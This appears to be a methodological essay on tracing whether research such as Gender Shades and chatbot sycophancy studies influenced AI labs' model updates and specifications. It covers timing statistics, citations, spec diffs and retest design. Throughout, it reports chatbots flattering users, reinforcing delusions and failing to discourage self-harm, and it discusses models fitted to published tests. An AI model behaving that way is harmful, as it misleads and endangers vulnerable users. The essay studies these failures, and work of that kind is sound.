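| 4 | Revisions of OpenAI's Model Spec | 14% | 28% | 48% |
| 12 | All changes to ChatGPT's everyday model | 37% | 63% | 86% |

The rate of 12 comes from a count of changes to most ChatGPT users' default model, leaving out voice, coding tools and backup models. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* list ten such changes between December 11, 2025 and October 7, 2026. Two more fall just outside those dates. Devicebase's *updating GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1* (2025) reports the switch to GPT-5.1 on November 12, 2025, and Releasebot lists an update on October 29, 2026.

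If anything, the formula understates the problem, because real updates are more evenly spaced than random ones. The longest gap between those 12 changes was 62 days. A study published on any day between the first and last changes, except August 6 or 7, would have been followed by a change to ChatGPT within 60 days. A researcher who had decided in advance to count any change as a success would almost certainly have found one.

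Most of those changes had nothing to do with any particular study, and the result depends heavily on what counts as relevant. For a study of sycophancy, a strict analyst might count only updates that OpenAI itself linked to flattery. There were two in about 18 months: the withdrawal of a GPT-4o update in April 2025, and the October 2026 update, which made GPT-6 less flattering for free users and those on the cheapest plan. At roughly one a year, the chance of a match within 60 days is 15%. A more generous analyst might add the update of February 10, 2026, which made answers "more measured and grounded in tone", and several others that adjusted the model's style. The chance then rises quickly. Analysts should fix the definition and the window before they look at the release notes, because they may be tempted to widen both after finding a near match.

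The number of studies matters as much as the number of updates. If researchers publish 12 papers on sycophancy a year, the same formula gives an 86% chance that at least one came out in the 60 days before any given update. Researchers whose paper came out in that window can then point to a striking coincidence, and those whose papers came out at other times will not write about the timing.

Amazon is a good test of the slower rate. Raji and Buolamwini's follow-up, dated January 24, 2019, found that Amazon's software also did badly on darker-skinned women. On March 18, 53 days later, Amazon announced that it had improved the accuracy of gender identification. Amazon Web Services' *Amazon Rekognition Launches Enhanced Face Analysis* (2019) describes this as the fifth model update since the service launched in late 2016, or about two a year. At that rate, there was roughly a 25% chance that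 an update would come within 53 days of the follow-up by accident.

An earlier announcement weakens the case further. Amazon Web Services promised improved "age, gender, and emotion attributes" in *Amazon Rekognition announces updates to its face detection, analysis, and recognition capabilities* (2018), published on November 21, two months before the audit came out. Publication of the audit therefore can't have started Amazon's work on gender, but an earlier private warning could have, since the researchers had run their tests in August 2018.

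These chances can replace the guess in the earlier worked example, which assumed a 60% chance of a change within 60 days without the study's influence. With 12 relevant updates a year, that chance is 86%, so the likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.86, or about 1.05, and the probability of influence rises from 20% to 21%. With two updates a year, the ratio is 3.2 and the probability rises to 45%. The 45% may be too high, because it assumes a 90% chance that an influenced lab acts within 60 days, which seems generous given *Gender Shades*.

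More importantly, the formula accounts only for coincidence, but a common cause would also tend to make a paper and a fix appear close together. If there is one, the true ratio is lower than the formula gives, and dates alone can't show how much lower. The order of events is therefore a hoop test, and closeness in time adds only weak support.

### Long lags

A long delay between staff learning of a study and deciding to make a change weakens the claim that the study was the trigger. If they had known about a paper for two years, something else must have changed to make them act this June and not last June. Time spent carrying out the decision doesn't count towards the delay. Microsoft's 189 days included revising its training data and collecting more, so it could have decided to act in the week the results arrived.

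Claims about content hold up better because a lab can adopt a dataset or a test that has gone unused for years. IBM released Diversity in Faces, a set of 1 million images, in January 2019 and cited *Gender Shades* when it did so, according to Quartz's *Why IBM abandoned its facial recognition program*. Although Raji and Buolamwini's follow-up came out the same month, it was too late to have prompted IBM's plan to publish a dataset of this kind, which Fortune had reported in June 2018. *Gender Shades*, which was almost a year old by January 2019, is much more likely to have shaped what IBM released.

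IBM's exit from facial recognition involved a longer delay. The company announced it in June 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd and more than two years after *Gender Shades*. Quartz's *Why IBM abandoned its facial recognition program* (2020) reported that IBM had quietly removed its face detection tool from public sale in September 2019 and had been winding the technology down for existing clients over several months. The protests may well explain why IBM made its announcement that week, and perhaps why the exit was complete, but they can't explain a removal nine months earlier. *Gender Shades* can't explain why IBM chose September 2019 either, but it could have helped persuade the company to drop facial analysis in particular while it kept developing software that detects objects.

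Dates can't confirm that a study caused a change made two years later. If a lab makes an average of two relevant updates a year at random times, there is a 98% chance that at least one will fall within two years after a study, even if the study had no influence. A long delay also gives findings time to reach a lab indirectly. By 2020, IBM's managers could have learned of the findings of *Gender Shades* from the press, the follow-up audit or a letter from a civil rights group, without reading the original paper.

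## What a citation in a lab's own document can show

A citation in a lab's announcement shows that somebody there knew of the study by the time the announcement came out, which dates alone can't show. But the lab decided on the change earlier, and may have learned of the study only after that. More specific citations prove more. Outsiders can check quite a lot if the lab prints a finding next to the sentence it rewrote, but nothing if it only thanks "experts".

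| What the document contains | What it commits the lab to | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| No study | Nothing about research | Only whether the silence is unusual for that lab |
| Unnamed "experts", "research" or "feedback" | Having consulted somebody | Almost nothing |
| The lab's own earlier work | A source inside the company | Whether the earlier work exists and resembles the change |
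| A named outside study | Knowing of that study by the publication date | Whether the study came early enough and fits the change |
| A link from a finding to a specific edit | A stated path from evidence to text | Whether the data support the edit, and whether the edit appeared |

### From silence to a named study

In May 2025, after withdrawing a GPT-4o update that flattered users, OpenAI published a postmortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. It names no outside study, but it does mention the company's own "research workstreams" on mirroring and emotional reliance, which had not yet become part of the checks before deployment. Staff had also been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while. Since OpenAI had people working on closely related problems and still launched the update without a specific test for sycophancy, outside papers probably had little effect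 on its launch process before the incident. However, its engineers could have borrowed the tests it promised afterwards from published work without saying so.

The missing citation is only weak evidence that the study had no influence, because a postmortem explains what went wrong inside a company and seldom reviews the literature. Suppose OpenAI would name a study in such a document 10% of the time if the study had influenced the changes, and 2% if it hadn't. Finding no citation would then lower a 20% probability of influence only to about 19%.

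Labs more often credit experts without naming them. OpenAI described its October 3, 2025 update to GPT-5 Instant as "guided by mental health experts". OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* credited "inputs from domain experts" for parts of the first version, and *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) credited "external feedback" for a major revision. Almost any researcher in the field could read such phrases as referring to their own work. If 20 research groups had published on the problem and the experts had relied on exactly one of them, each group would have a 5% chance of being the one. More likely, the experts drew on their training, their experience with patients and many papers.

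A citation is slightly better evidence when it names an organization. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) reports that the American Psychological Association reviewed an early draft of the new principles for users under 18. This claim is checkable because the association could deny it. Since a draft already existed, the review could have shaped later drafts but not the decision to write one. OpenAI quotes the association's chief executive on how developers should treat young users in general, but doesn't identify any sentence that the review changed. It also calls its approach "grounded in developmental science" without naming any of the science.

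A lab can also cite itself. In an October 27, 2025 post about sensitive conversations, OpenAI said that its categories for emotional reliance build on its own prior work. This statement is credible, and it is weak evidence against the claim that outside research supplied the categories, because OpenAI credits another source. But a lab's own work can include outside researchers, as OpenAI's joint study with the MIT Media Lab did.

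IBM and Microsoft both named *Gender Shades* in 2018 when they announced improvements to their face analysis. IBM's chief architect, however, denied that the new model was specifically a response to the paper.

*Gender Shades* was so well known that the companies were likely to cite it whether or not it had influenced them. After the coverage in the *New York Times*, an announcement of better accuracy that ignored the audit would have looked evasive. Suppose the chance of a citation was 80% if the study had influenced the release and 40% if it had not. The likelihood ratio is then 2, so the citation raises a 20% probability of influence to 33%. With the ratio of 5 from the earlier worked example, the probability would have risen to 56%. The higher ratio is appropriate for a citation to an obscure paper that nobody was asking the company about.

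### OpenAI's survey and the edits it promised

The most complete record linking a finding to an edit comes from a survey that OpenAI ran itself. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries and compared their views with its Model Spec. Without reading the Spec, each participant reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where people reasonably differ about what a model should do, ranked four possible responses to each, and explained their rankings.

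To find where the Spec disagreed with people, the researchers had a reasoning model, which they called the Model Spec Ranker, rank the same responses by applying the Spec's text. People agreed with it about 80% of the time on average. If the researchers measured agreement over the six pairs that four responses make, random rankings would have agreed half the time, and people and the ranker ordered roughly one pair in five differently. The 80% figure may overstate how well the Spec matches people's judgments. OpenAI acknowledges that the ranker's earlier training on human preferences probably affected how it read the text, so it might agree with people even where the Spec gives it no reason to.

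The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The team turned them into proposals in two ways. In one, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the disagreements, drafted changes to the Spec, and reran the ranker to see which drafts brought the ranker closer to the participants. In the other, a researcher read the responses and wrote proposals, and a model then judged whether the participants' written explanations supported them. The researcher caught things the automated method missed, such as a conversation in which participants would want the model to recognize indirect suicidal intent.

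OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally, adopting some, deferring others and setting others aside. It promised to include the adopted edits in the next release of the Spec and put the survey data online. As a result, this is one of the few cases where an outsider can follow most of the steps Mayne's method requires, from the finding to the proposal to the text.

The Model Spec dated October 27, 2025 (OpenAI, 2025) contains one of the edits, on political persuasion, almost word for word. According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a software vendor's summary of the post, the old sentence allowed "general persuasive political content" that wasn't manipulative. The replacement allowed content for "an unspecified or broad audience", whatever the topic, politician or party. The edit probably first appeared in the previous version, dated September 12, which came 16 days after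 the post. In its notes on that version, OpenAI credited the collective alignment process with improvements to two parts of the Spec, one of which contains the political rule.

The October text also fits the finding about pseudoscience. In one example, a user asks for a paragraph against conversion therapy, and the model is supposed to write it. The text is consistent with OpenAI's rejection of some proposals too. Many participants wanted the model to tailor political content to particular people, and a large share wanted erotica for consenting adults, but OpenAI still barred both in October, apart from narrow exceptions for sexual material in contexts such as science and art.

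If OpenAI eventually allows erotica, the survey could easily get too much credit. According to a comment in the Spec, many users and developers had supported a "grown-up mode" after its first version came out in May 2024, and OpenAI was exploring how to offer one. The survey would be a possible contributor to the change, but not the first.

Even for the political edit, the cause is still partly uncertain. The reviewers weighed participants' preferences alongside product and behavior changes that OpenAI describes as "already in flight", so another team may have drafted the broader wording before the survey closed. The public data can show whether participants wanted that wording, but not whether it was already in a draft, and the researchers never showed participants the final proposals. On the four-step scale, the claim that the survey shaped this sentence is comfortably plausible. To call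 it contributory, we would have to rule out an earlier draft with the broader wording, and only OpenAI has the drafts.

The political edit was also small. OpenAI separated clarifications, where participants wanted what the Spec already meant, from changes of principle. It warned that changes would be harder to get adopted at the higher levels of its hierarchy of instructions. The political rule is at the top level, which neither users nor developers can override. OpenAI clarified the rule's wording and kept the ban on targeted manipulation.

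Outside researchers should be careful about treating this case as encouraging. All four core contributors were working on a project OpenAI had chosen to run, and the research team revised its proposals by hand while taking part in the internal reviews. Independent researchers have no comparable way to defend a finding when an internal reviewer objects to it. The case does show that OpenAI can document how evidence led to the text when it wants to.

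### Research that shaped a decision and research that decorates one

When a lab's document cites a study, the citation alone may not show whether the study shaped the decision or the lab added the citation after deciding. Scholars of government studied the same problem decades ago.

Carol Weiss, an American sociologist who studied how officials use research, is the usual source for the distinction between instrumental, conceptual and symbolic use. In instrumental use, a finding leads to a particular decision. In conceptual use, research changes how people understand a problem without settling any one decision. In symbolic use, people cite research to support a position they already hold.

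If the survey produced the new political wording, that was instrumental use. Conceptual use is a better guess for "Respect real-world ties", a section OpenAI added to the Spec in October 2025 that discourages language that could isolate people or make them emotionally reliant on the model. Staff who had spent a few years hearing about lonely users and companion chatbots might well come to regard reliance as a harm without being able to name the paper that convinced them. Weiss thought that much of the influence of research on government worked this way, as officials gradually absorbed ideas and forgot where they came from. A standard that requires citations will miss nearly all of this kind of influence.

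A paper used symbolically, to support a view someone already holds, can still influence a lab's decision. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that anyone at the company can propose a change to the Spec, and that a broad group from different departments approves the final updates. An engineer who has wanted a stricter rule on flattery for a year might find a paper that supports it and use it to win over a skeptical product manager. The paper didn't change the engineer's opinion, but it influenced the lab, which hadn't decided yet. If the engineer had found the same paper a week after the approval and added it to the announcement, it would not have influenced the decision, though the announcement could be identical.

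Outsiders who can't see the drafts have to judge from the published text. They can ask whether the argument would change if the reference were removed. The principles in OpenAI's post on teen protections would read the same without the phrase about developmental science, but removing the survey from the collective alignment post would leave the edits with no stated reason. A reference that the argument depends on is better evidence than one that could be removed without affecting it, though a skilled writer can make a late addition look essential.

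### Influence that leaves no citation

Research can also reach a lab through hiring. When a lab hires a study's author, it gains the author's ideas, and within a year it can truthfully describe the next version of that research as its own prior work. An outsider who looks only at references to outside studies would count a move like Gebru's from Stanford to Microsoft as a decline in outside influence.

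Private advice is just as hard to see. OpenAI set up an Expert Council on Well-Being and AI in October 2025 and says the council's work informed its guidance on parental controls and notifications to parents. It also consults a network of physicians. Any of these advisers could have brought up a particular paper in a meeting, and the company's announcement would refer to it only as "expert guidance", if at all.

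Staff can also drop references when they condense documents. OpenAI describes much of the work on the Model Spec as "translation", in which staff take existing work on behavior, safety and policy and make it simpler and more consistent. Suppose a study persuades a policy team to adopt a rule, and the team cites the study in an internal document. Another employee then condenses that document to two sentences for the Spec and leaves out the citation, without trying to hide anything.

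A lab facing lawsuits over its chatbot has a legal reason to announce a fix without saying what prompted it. American courts generally don't accept a later repair as proof that a company was negligent, but a sentence crediting a study from March may help a plaintiff show that the company knew of the danger in March. Studies that document serious harm are the most likely to end up in court, so a missing citation to one of them is even weaker evidence than usual that the study had no influence.

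Sometimes the only sign that research influenced a lab's document is shared vocabulary. This is usually weak evidence, since terms like "sycophancy" and "emotional reliance" also spread through the press and conferences. A shared example may be stronger evidence. In an example from OpenAI's October 2025 Spec, a user who has lost their job and can't pay the rent asks where to buy a rope. The model should respond to the possible risk of suicide instead of listing shops. *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers*, published earlier that year by Jared Moore and colleagues, included a similar test message, in which a user who had just lost their job asked which bridges in New York were taller than 25 meters.

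The two share more than a topic, since each pairs a lost job with an innocent-sounding request for the means of suicide. But clinicians have long known that people hint at suicide indirectly, and two careful writers could have come up with the pairing separately. OpenAI's own survey had also led its researchers to the subject of indirect suicidal intent. The resemblance does little more than make influence worth investigating.

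Patents offer a way to look for citations on a larger scale, because applicants for a US patent must disclose earlier work that they know bears on whether the invention is new. In *The Narrow Depth and Breadth of Corporate Responsible AI Research*, Nur Ahmed and colleagues (2024) analyzed 32 million patent citations and found that industry patents rarely build on research into the ethical, social and legal sides of AI.

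That finding is a good reason to start with low expectations about whether such work gets into commercial technology, but it can't settle whether a particular study changed a particular lab. Companies patent inventions, not rules against encouraging emotional dependence or decisions to hold back a model. Labs also keep many training methods secret instead of patenting them, and patent examiners add some citations themselves, so an inventor may never have read a paper that the patent lists. The finding is most informative about technical methods and least informative about specifications and release decisions, where sociotechnical research seems more likely to have an effect.

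### Comparing versions of a specification

A public specification lets outsiders see exactly which words changed, whether or not it cites a study. OpenAI keeps the source text of the Model Spec in a public repository, with an archive of every version released since February 12, 2025. An analyst can use a text comparison tool to find the differences between the last version before a study and the first one after it.

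A raw comparison of two versions of the Spec can show changes in wording where the rules may have stayed the same. In September 2025, for example, OpenAI renamed the top level of authority from "Platform" to "Root". The October 2026 reorganization would make this problem far worse. According to the company's note, which Releasebot reproduces, the Spec now also calls the model "GPT" instead of "the assistant", so a comparison tool would mark nearly every paragraph as new. The analyst has to replace the renamed terms in the older copy and match the sections by subject before comparing the versions. The same revision also dropped most of the detailed guidance on style, so if a rule that once seemed to come from a study has vanished, OpenAI may have removed it only as part of that cleanup.

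For each real change, the useful facts are the wording before and after, the first version that contains the change, and the rule's level of authority. The level can matter more than the wording. Turning a guideline that users can override just by how they phrase a request into a root rule that nobody can override is a bigger decision than rewriting three paragraphs of advice, even if the wording stays the same.

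The date a passage first appeared can rule out some explanations for it. If the Spec's rope example was already in the February 2025 version, neither Moore's study nor the survey can be its source. If it first appeared in September, the survey is a strong candidate. If it first appeared in October, it came with a wider expansion of the Spec's mental health guidance. That expansion had several possible causes, so the case for any one study is weaker.

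Matching edits to studies by eye is risky, because people who are looking for a resemblance tend to find one. A simple control is to include studies published too late to have influenced the edits, barring early drafts and private warnings. A reader gets the list of edits and a shuffled pile of undated papers, half from the six months before the new version and half from the six months after. If the later papers match the edits as well as the earlier ones do, the resemblance comes from a shared topic. If the earlier papers match much better, that is evidence of influence, though news events that prompted both the papers and the edits could produce the same pattern.

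Comparing versions of OpenAI's Model Spec shows only how the lab intends its models to behave. OpenAI usually aims to keep the Spec zero to three months ahead of its models' behavior, but it sometimes trains models on a change before adding it to the Spec, as it did with the mental health update of October 2025. The archive also doesn't record who proposed an edit or why.

Labs could add that information, but the 2026 documents contain little of it. In its March 2026 account, OpenAI says that public feedback, problems noticed by staff, policy changes, and new products usually drive updates to the Spec. It doesn't list outside research separately. Such research would presumably count as public feedback, which OpenAI credits with many changes since 2024 without saying which feedback led to which edits. The notes on the August and October 2026 versions name no studies, though both refer readers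 to blog posts for more.

Anthropic isn't much more specific. When it published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026, it said it had sought comments from various outside experts, but it didn't match their comments to passages. Its 2023 constitution was easier to trace because Anthropic listed the principles under their sources, which included the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, Apple's terms of service and rules DeepMind had written for a chatbot called Sparrow.

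## Measuring whether model behavior changed

To find out whether a model behaves differently, somebody has to test it before and after the supposed change and make sure that little else differs between the two tests. Comparing two versions of the model's specification can't show this, because the model can still break a newly added rule, and a lab can retrain a model without editing anything public.

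| What a sound test needs | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The same held-out items, meaning questions that the lab has not seen and so cannot have trained on | New questions may be easier, and the lab may have taught the model to pass the old ones |
| Snapshots, meaning fixed versions of a model that researchers can test again later | Nobody knows which version gave the answers |
| Repeated sampling | Chance variation looks like a change |
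| Settings that match the product | The test measures a system that few people use |
| Scoring blind to version | Graders who expect the new model to be better may rate it higher |

The result works as a hoop test. If researchers take credit for making a chatbot less sycophantic and a sound test finds no difference, their claim fails. Finding a difference would not establish what caused it.

### The Gender Shades retest

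The follow-up to *Gender Shades* is a well-documented example, though it tested facial analysis software, not chatbots. The original audit tested software from Microsoft, IBM and Face++ in May 2017. Raji and Buolamwini repeated it on August 21, 2018, after all three companies had released new versions, and added Kairos, a small face recognition company, and Amazon.

The software again had to tell men's faces from women's. The set of photographs, called the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, was 44.6% women and 46.4% darker-skinned people. Some widely used face datasets of the time had as few as 5.4% darker-skinned people. Faces the software failed to detect did not count.

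| Company | Error for darker-skinned women, May 2017 | Same, August 2018 | Gap between best- and worst-served groups, May 2017 | Same, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.52% | 20.8 points | 1.52 points |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| IBM | 34.7% | 16.97% | 34.4 points | 16.71 points |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.37% | Not tested | 31.37 points |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% | Not tested | 22.5 points |

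At the three named companies, the error rate for darker-skinned women fell by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points, while the rate for lighter-skinned men fell by at most 0.3 points. The software had already made almost no mistakes on lighter-skinned men, so their error rate could hardly fall. The difference is therefore not enough to show that the companies were responding specifically to the audit's finding that darker-skinned women were the worst-served group.

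Proportional reductions are a fairer comparison than percentage points. Overall error fell by about 92% at Microsoft, 84% at Face++ and 64% at IBM. For darker-skinned women, it fell by 93%, 88% and 51%. A company could have produced similar numbers by building a much better classifier, without paying special attention to darker-skinned women. The improvement was real and large, but less specific to that group than it looks in percentage points.

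### The missing baseline

Improvement at the named companies might have been part of a general trend, since everyone's software was getting better. Economists often deal with this problem using a method called difference-in-differences:

(named after − named before) − (unnamed after − unnamed before)

The effect of being named in the study is the change at the companies it named minus the change at similar companies it didn't name, provided that the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. The change at the unnamed companies stands in for what would have happened anyway.

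For darker-skinned women, average error at the named companies fell from 30.0% to 7.5%. Amazon and Kairos averaged 26.9% in August 2018. The formula becomes:

(7.5 − 30.0) − (26.9 − ?)

The researchers had no 2017 results for Amazon or Kairos, so the effect can't be calculated. It would be a drop of 22.5 points if the two companies also averaged 26.9% in 2017, but only 9.4 points if they had come down from 40%. The researchers acknowledge that they can't draw conclusions about how fast the unnamed companies improved, but also conclude that the audit was much more effective at reducing disparities in the products it targeted. Penn HCI, a human-computer interaction group at the University of Pennsylvania, goes further in a 2026 course slide, telling students that services improved at the companies the researchers contacted but not at the others.

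The data do support a weaker claim, that the named companies very probably improved more than the unnamed ones. The two brackets would cancel out only if Amazon and Kairos had averaged about 49% error in 2017, roughly what tossing a coin would give. Even for the women with the darkest skin, the worst error rate in the original audit was 46.8%, according to The Urban News' *Addressing Gender and Racial Bias in Facial Recognition Technology*.

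The comparison companies were a poor match, so we can't conclude that naming the other companies caused the change. The researchers picked Amazon after news that police were using its software, and Kairos because it had publicly engaged with *Gender Shades*. A company that has already responded to a study can't show what happens without the study. Amazon had also been exposed to the research. SBS's *Amazon is pushing facial technology that a study says could be biased* reported in January 2019 that Buolamwini had sent the company preliminary results seven months earlier, a couple of months before the retest.

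If the research also pushed Amazon and Kairos to improve, the formula would understate its influence. The formula could equally overstate that influence. IBM's chief architect said that the company's new model was under way well before the researchers wrote to it, yet the formula would count that model as an effect of the audit. With only three companies in one group and two in the other, one such case can change the result a lot.

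### Fitting to the test

A company can also raise its score by training on the test, without improving its product much. Raji and Buolamwini report that nobody shared their benchmark with the public or any company between the two audits. But the original paper described it in enough detail to rebuild, and parliaments post their members' photographs online. IBM tested itself on a replica, and VentureBeat reported that Amazon had run tests on "similar data downloaded from parliamentary websites". A system trained on such pictures might improve on politicians' faces but not on other people's. Raji and Buolamwini recognized this risk and suggested testing on a separate set of faces.

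A better score on one task may also be weak evidence of better performance on another. In 2019, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 face recognition algorithms on whether two photographs showed the same person. Depending on the algorithm, false matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones.

Fitting to a test is bad for users, but it can help establish influence. Suppose researchers write 1,000 test questions, publish a random half and keep the rest private. A year later, a model does 30 points better on the published questions and 5 points better on the private ones. General progress would have raised both scores by about the same amount, so the extra 25 points must come from the published questions. This would be nearly conclusive evidence of influence on the content of training, but it would also suggest that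 the real improvement was small. The one remaining innocent explanation is that the lab scraped the questions from the web along with everything else and never decided to use them.

### Knowing which model answered

Face analysis software normally gives the same answer for the same photograph, and the companies released new versions only occasionally. Chatbots change more often, sometimes without notice.

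Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, tested how ChatGPT responds to users with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. In early October 2025, they ran some of their tests through OpenAI's API, the interface developers use to send requests to a model. They compared the GPT-5 results with mid-August results from Spiral-Bench, an earlier test by team member Sam Paech that used the same model name and the same 14 opening prompts. In August, GPT-5 had shown about ten times as much negative behavior, such as reinforcing a delusion, as positive behavior, such as pushing back. By October the ratio had reversed. OpenAI's October 3 update to GPT-5 Instant may explain the reversal, but only if the October tests came after it.

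Dated snapshots avoid some of this trouble, where labs offer them. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 has a dated snapshot and that Anthropic's model names from version 4.6 onward refer to fixed versions. Google's preview models have no fixed version that researchers can select.

A model's behavior may change even when its name doesn't. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) compares Claude Sonnet 4.6 in June and August through the same channel. By August, the effect of option order had roughly halved and the model had begun refusing two questions about veterinary matters, but another measure of bias hadn't changed. Anthropic might have changed how it runs the model rather than the model itself, and an outsider couldn't tell which.

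Labs also retire old models, after which outsiders can't run the "before" test, so researchers need to run it while they can and save every answer. In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) released 57,000 responses from four chatbots, which others could use as a baseline for years. Saved answers can't settle everything, because nobody can ask a model a new question once it no longer runs.

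### Telling change from noise

Most chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the same model can answer the same question in two ways. *RADE* (2026) proposes a simple statistic for the difference between two versions:

D = Pr[g_old(x) ≠ g_new(x)]

Here x is a request, g(x) is the type of response a version of the model gives, such as answering or declining, and D is the share of requests for which the type changes between versions. D doesn't measure changes within a type. If a new version still answered every question but flattered users less, D would be zero, and researchers would have to score the flattery separately.

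D also needs a baseline. Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 across several months of 2023 and checked how often a version disagreed with itself when they repeated a request. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) gives their figures as 2.8% and 7.0%. If an old version disagrees with itself on 7% of requests and with the new version on 9%, there is little sign of change.

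The same check works over time. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) tracks chatbots' ratings for 25 days and uses two runs on the same day to measure noise. For Gemini and three settings of Claude, ratings of presidential actions 25 days apart differed by 0.46 to 0.62 points on average. Most of that difference was present after one day, partly because the order of the questions changed daily. It grew by only 0.06 to 0.14 points by the twenty-fifth day, so little of it appears to be drift.

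The number of questions matters too. If a model sides with the user about half the time, the 95% margin of error on the difference between two versions is roughly:

1.96 × √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / n)

The margin of error when comparing two versions of a model is 14 percentage points with 100 questions and 3 with 2,000. Asking both versions the same questions usually narrows it further. Klem and Peters put each prompt to the consumer chatbots three times. On three of their measures, the three answers got the same verdict only 76% of the time. But when each average covered 1,000 prompts, the three runs led to the same conclusion in 15 of 16 comparisons.

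### Testing the product people use

Klem and Peters compared the chatbots' consumer websites with their APIs. They measured four kinds of sycophancy in conversations about personal conflicts: validating the user, softening criticism, accepting the user's account of the situation, and siding with the user regardless of which party the user was. They found the following rates of sycophancy for the four kinds combined.

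| Chatbot | Consumer website | API |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 81.6% | 63.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.8% | 45.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 57.4% | 47.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 60.5% | 68.3% |

A researcher who tested ChatGPT through the API in the spring and through the website in the fall could have reported an 18-point rise in sycophancy even if OpenAI had changed nothing. No standard correction would fix this, because DeepSeek was more sycophantic through the API. In Kirgis and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o also showed nearly twice as much negative behavior through the API as in the chat interface. Yet a review that Klem and Peters cite found that 96% of 113 sycophancy studies had mainly used APIs.

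Whether a retest uses the API or the consumer app matters for attribution because a lab can respond to a study by changing only the product. Keough (2026), in *The Granularity Gap*, gave Gemini models a short system prompt telling them to put truth above agreement. Average sycophancy fell from 2.21 to 1.16 on a scale from 1 to 5. If Google had added those lines to its consumer app, a retest through the API would have missed the whole effect. *Syco-bench* runs each of its four sycophancy tests with and without the system prompt from the provider's website. This helps separate the prompt's effect from the model's, though not from the effects of features such as memory.

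Long conversations create another mismatch, because most tests are short. In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) had each model write the next reply at many points in real chat histories from 18 people who had suffered psychological harm. Models behaved worse with more history. When a user had expressed suicidal thoughts, adding 350 earlier messages raised the rate at which models failed to discourage self-harm from 30.0% to 41.1%. A lab could therefore fix the behavior that a 20-message test measures without fixing it in much longer conversations.

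Moore and colleagues' method gives every version the same conversation, but most of the earlier replies in it came from a different model. Kirgis and colleagues instead had another AI model play the user for 20 turns, so the conversation contained the tested model's own replies, but no two versions faced the same conversation after the first message. Fixed histories are better for a before-and-after comparison, while simulated users are better for finding out how badly a conversation can go.

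### Worst cases improve by themselves

*DelusionEval* also shows why collecting a chatbot's worst answers and retesting it later can mislead. Moore and colleagues chose conversations in which harmful behavior had occurred, most of them with GPT-4o. In the original transcripts, 62.2% of the replies were sycophantic, compared with 35.5% when the researchers ran GPT-4o again on the same conversations. Encouragement of delusions and similar behavior fell from 86.2% to 50.3%.

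Selection probably explains most of this. A random process will sometimes produce an unusually bad answer, and the next attempt will tend to be closer to average. Moore and colleagues add that the original conversations may have used system prompts, memory or slightly different model versions that the rerun lacked. GPT-5.4, a later model, scored about 21% for sycophancy. That is 41 points lower than the original transcripts, but GPT-4o's own rerun was also about 27 points lower.

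Many complaints about chatbots begin with a screenshot of a shocking answer, so it is easy to make the mistake of basing the "before" figure on the answers that got the prompts chosen. That figure has to come from running the old model again on those prompts.

### Who grades the answers

Graders can make a model's behavior appear to change when it hasn't. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, research assistants pasted messages into the chat interface for GPT-4o or GPT-5 and graded the replies as they came in, so they knew which model they were grading. Their grades agreed only moderately, with a correlation of 0.41 across the eight behaviors. The main findings held when GPT-5 graded the replies instead, though GPT-5 was judging a model from its own family. Klem and Peters hid the model's name and the means of access from the two people who checked their automated grades.

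An automated grader is also a model, and its maker may update it between the two rounds. Keough couldn't confirm that the same model had graded every response. The main grader was also one of the eight models under test, and it gave itself the lowest sycophancy score. The human check was weak too, because the five raters included Keough and three family members. Keough is unusually open about these problems. The simplest protection against a change in the grader is to save the old answers, mix them with the new ones in random order, and have one grader score them all in a single session.

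### Sycophancy across versions and rival labs

A few studies from 2025 and 2026 ran the same test on successive versions of a model. Keough ran 350 prompts designed to invite sycophancy on eight versions of Gemini from three generations, and Moore and colleagues tested several generations of GPT.

| Measure | Older | Middle | Newer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keough: average sycophancy, 1 to 5 | Gemini 2.0 Flash: 1.43 | Gemini 2.5 Flash: 1.71 | Gemini 3.0 Flash: 1.53 |
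| Moore and colleagues: sycophantic replies | GPT-4 Turbo: about 21% | GPT-4o: 35.5% | GPT-5.4: about 21% |
| Moore and colleagues: delusion-related replies | GPT-4 Turbo: 32.3% | GPT-4o: 50.3% | GPT-5.4: 15.6% |

Compared with the first column, much of the improvement between the last two columns looks like labs undoing an earlier mistake. Research may still have influenced them, because a study may have helped a lab notice the mistake. But a lab also has its own reasons to reverse a change that went wrong, so a return to the old level is weaker evidence of influence than an improvement beyond it. GPT-5.4 improved beyond the old level on delusions and on discouraging harm, which it did 63.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for GPT-4 Turbo.

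Kirgis and colleagues ran 56 conversations in all. In the chat interface, they found about three times as much negative behavior in GPT-4o as in GPT-5, though GPT-5 still averaged nearly one sycophantic act per turn.

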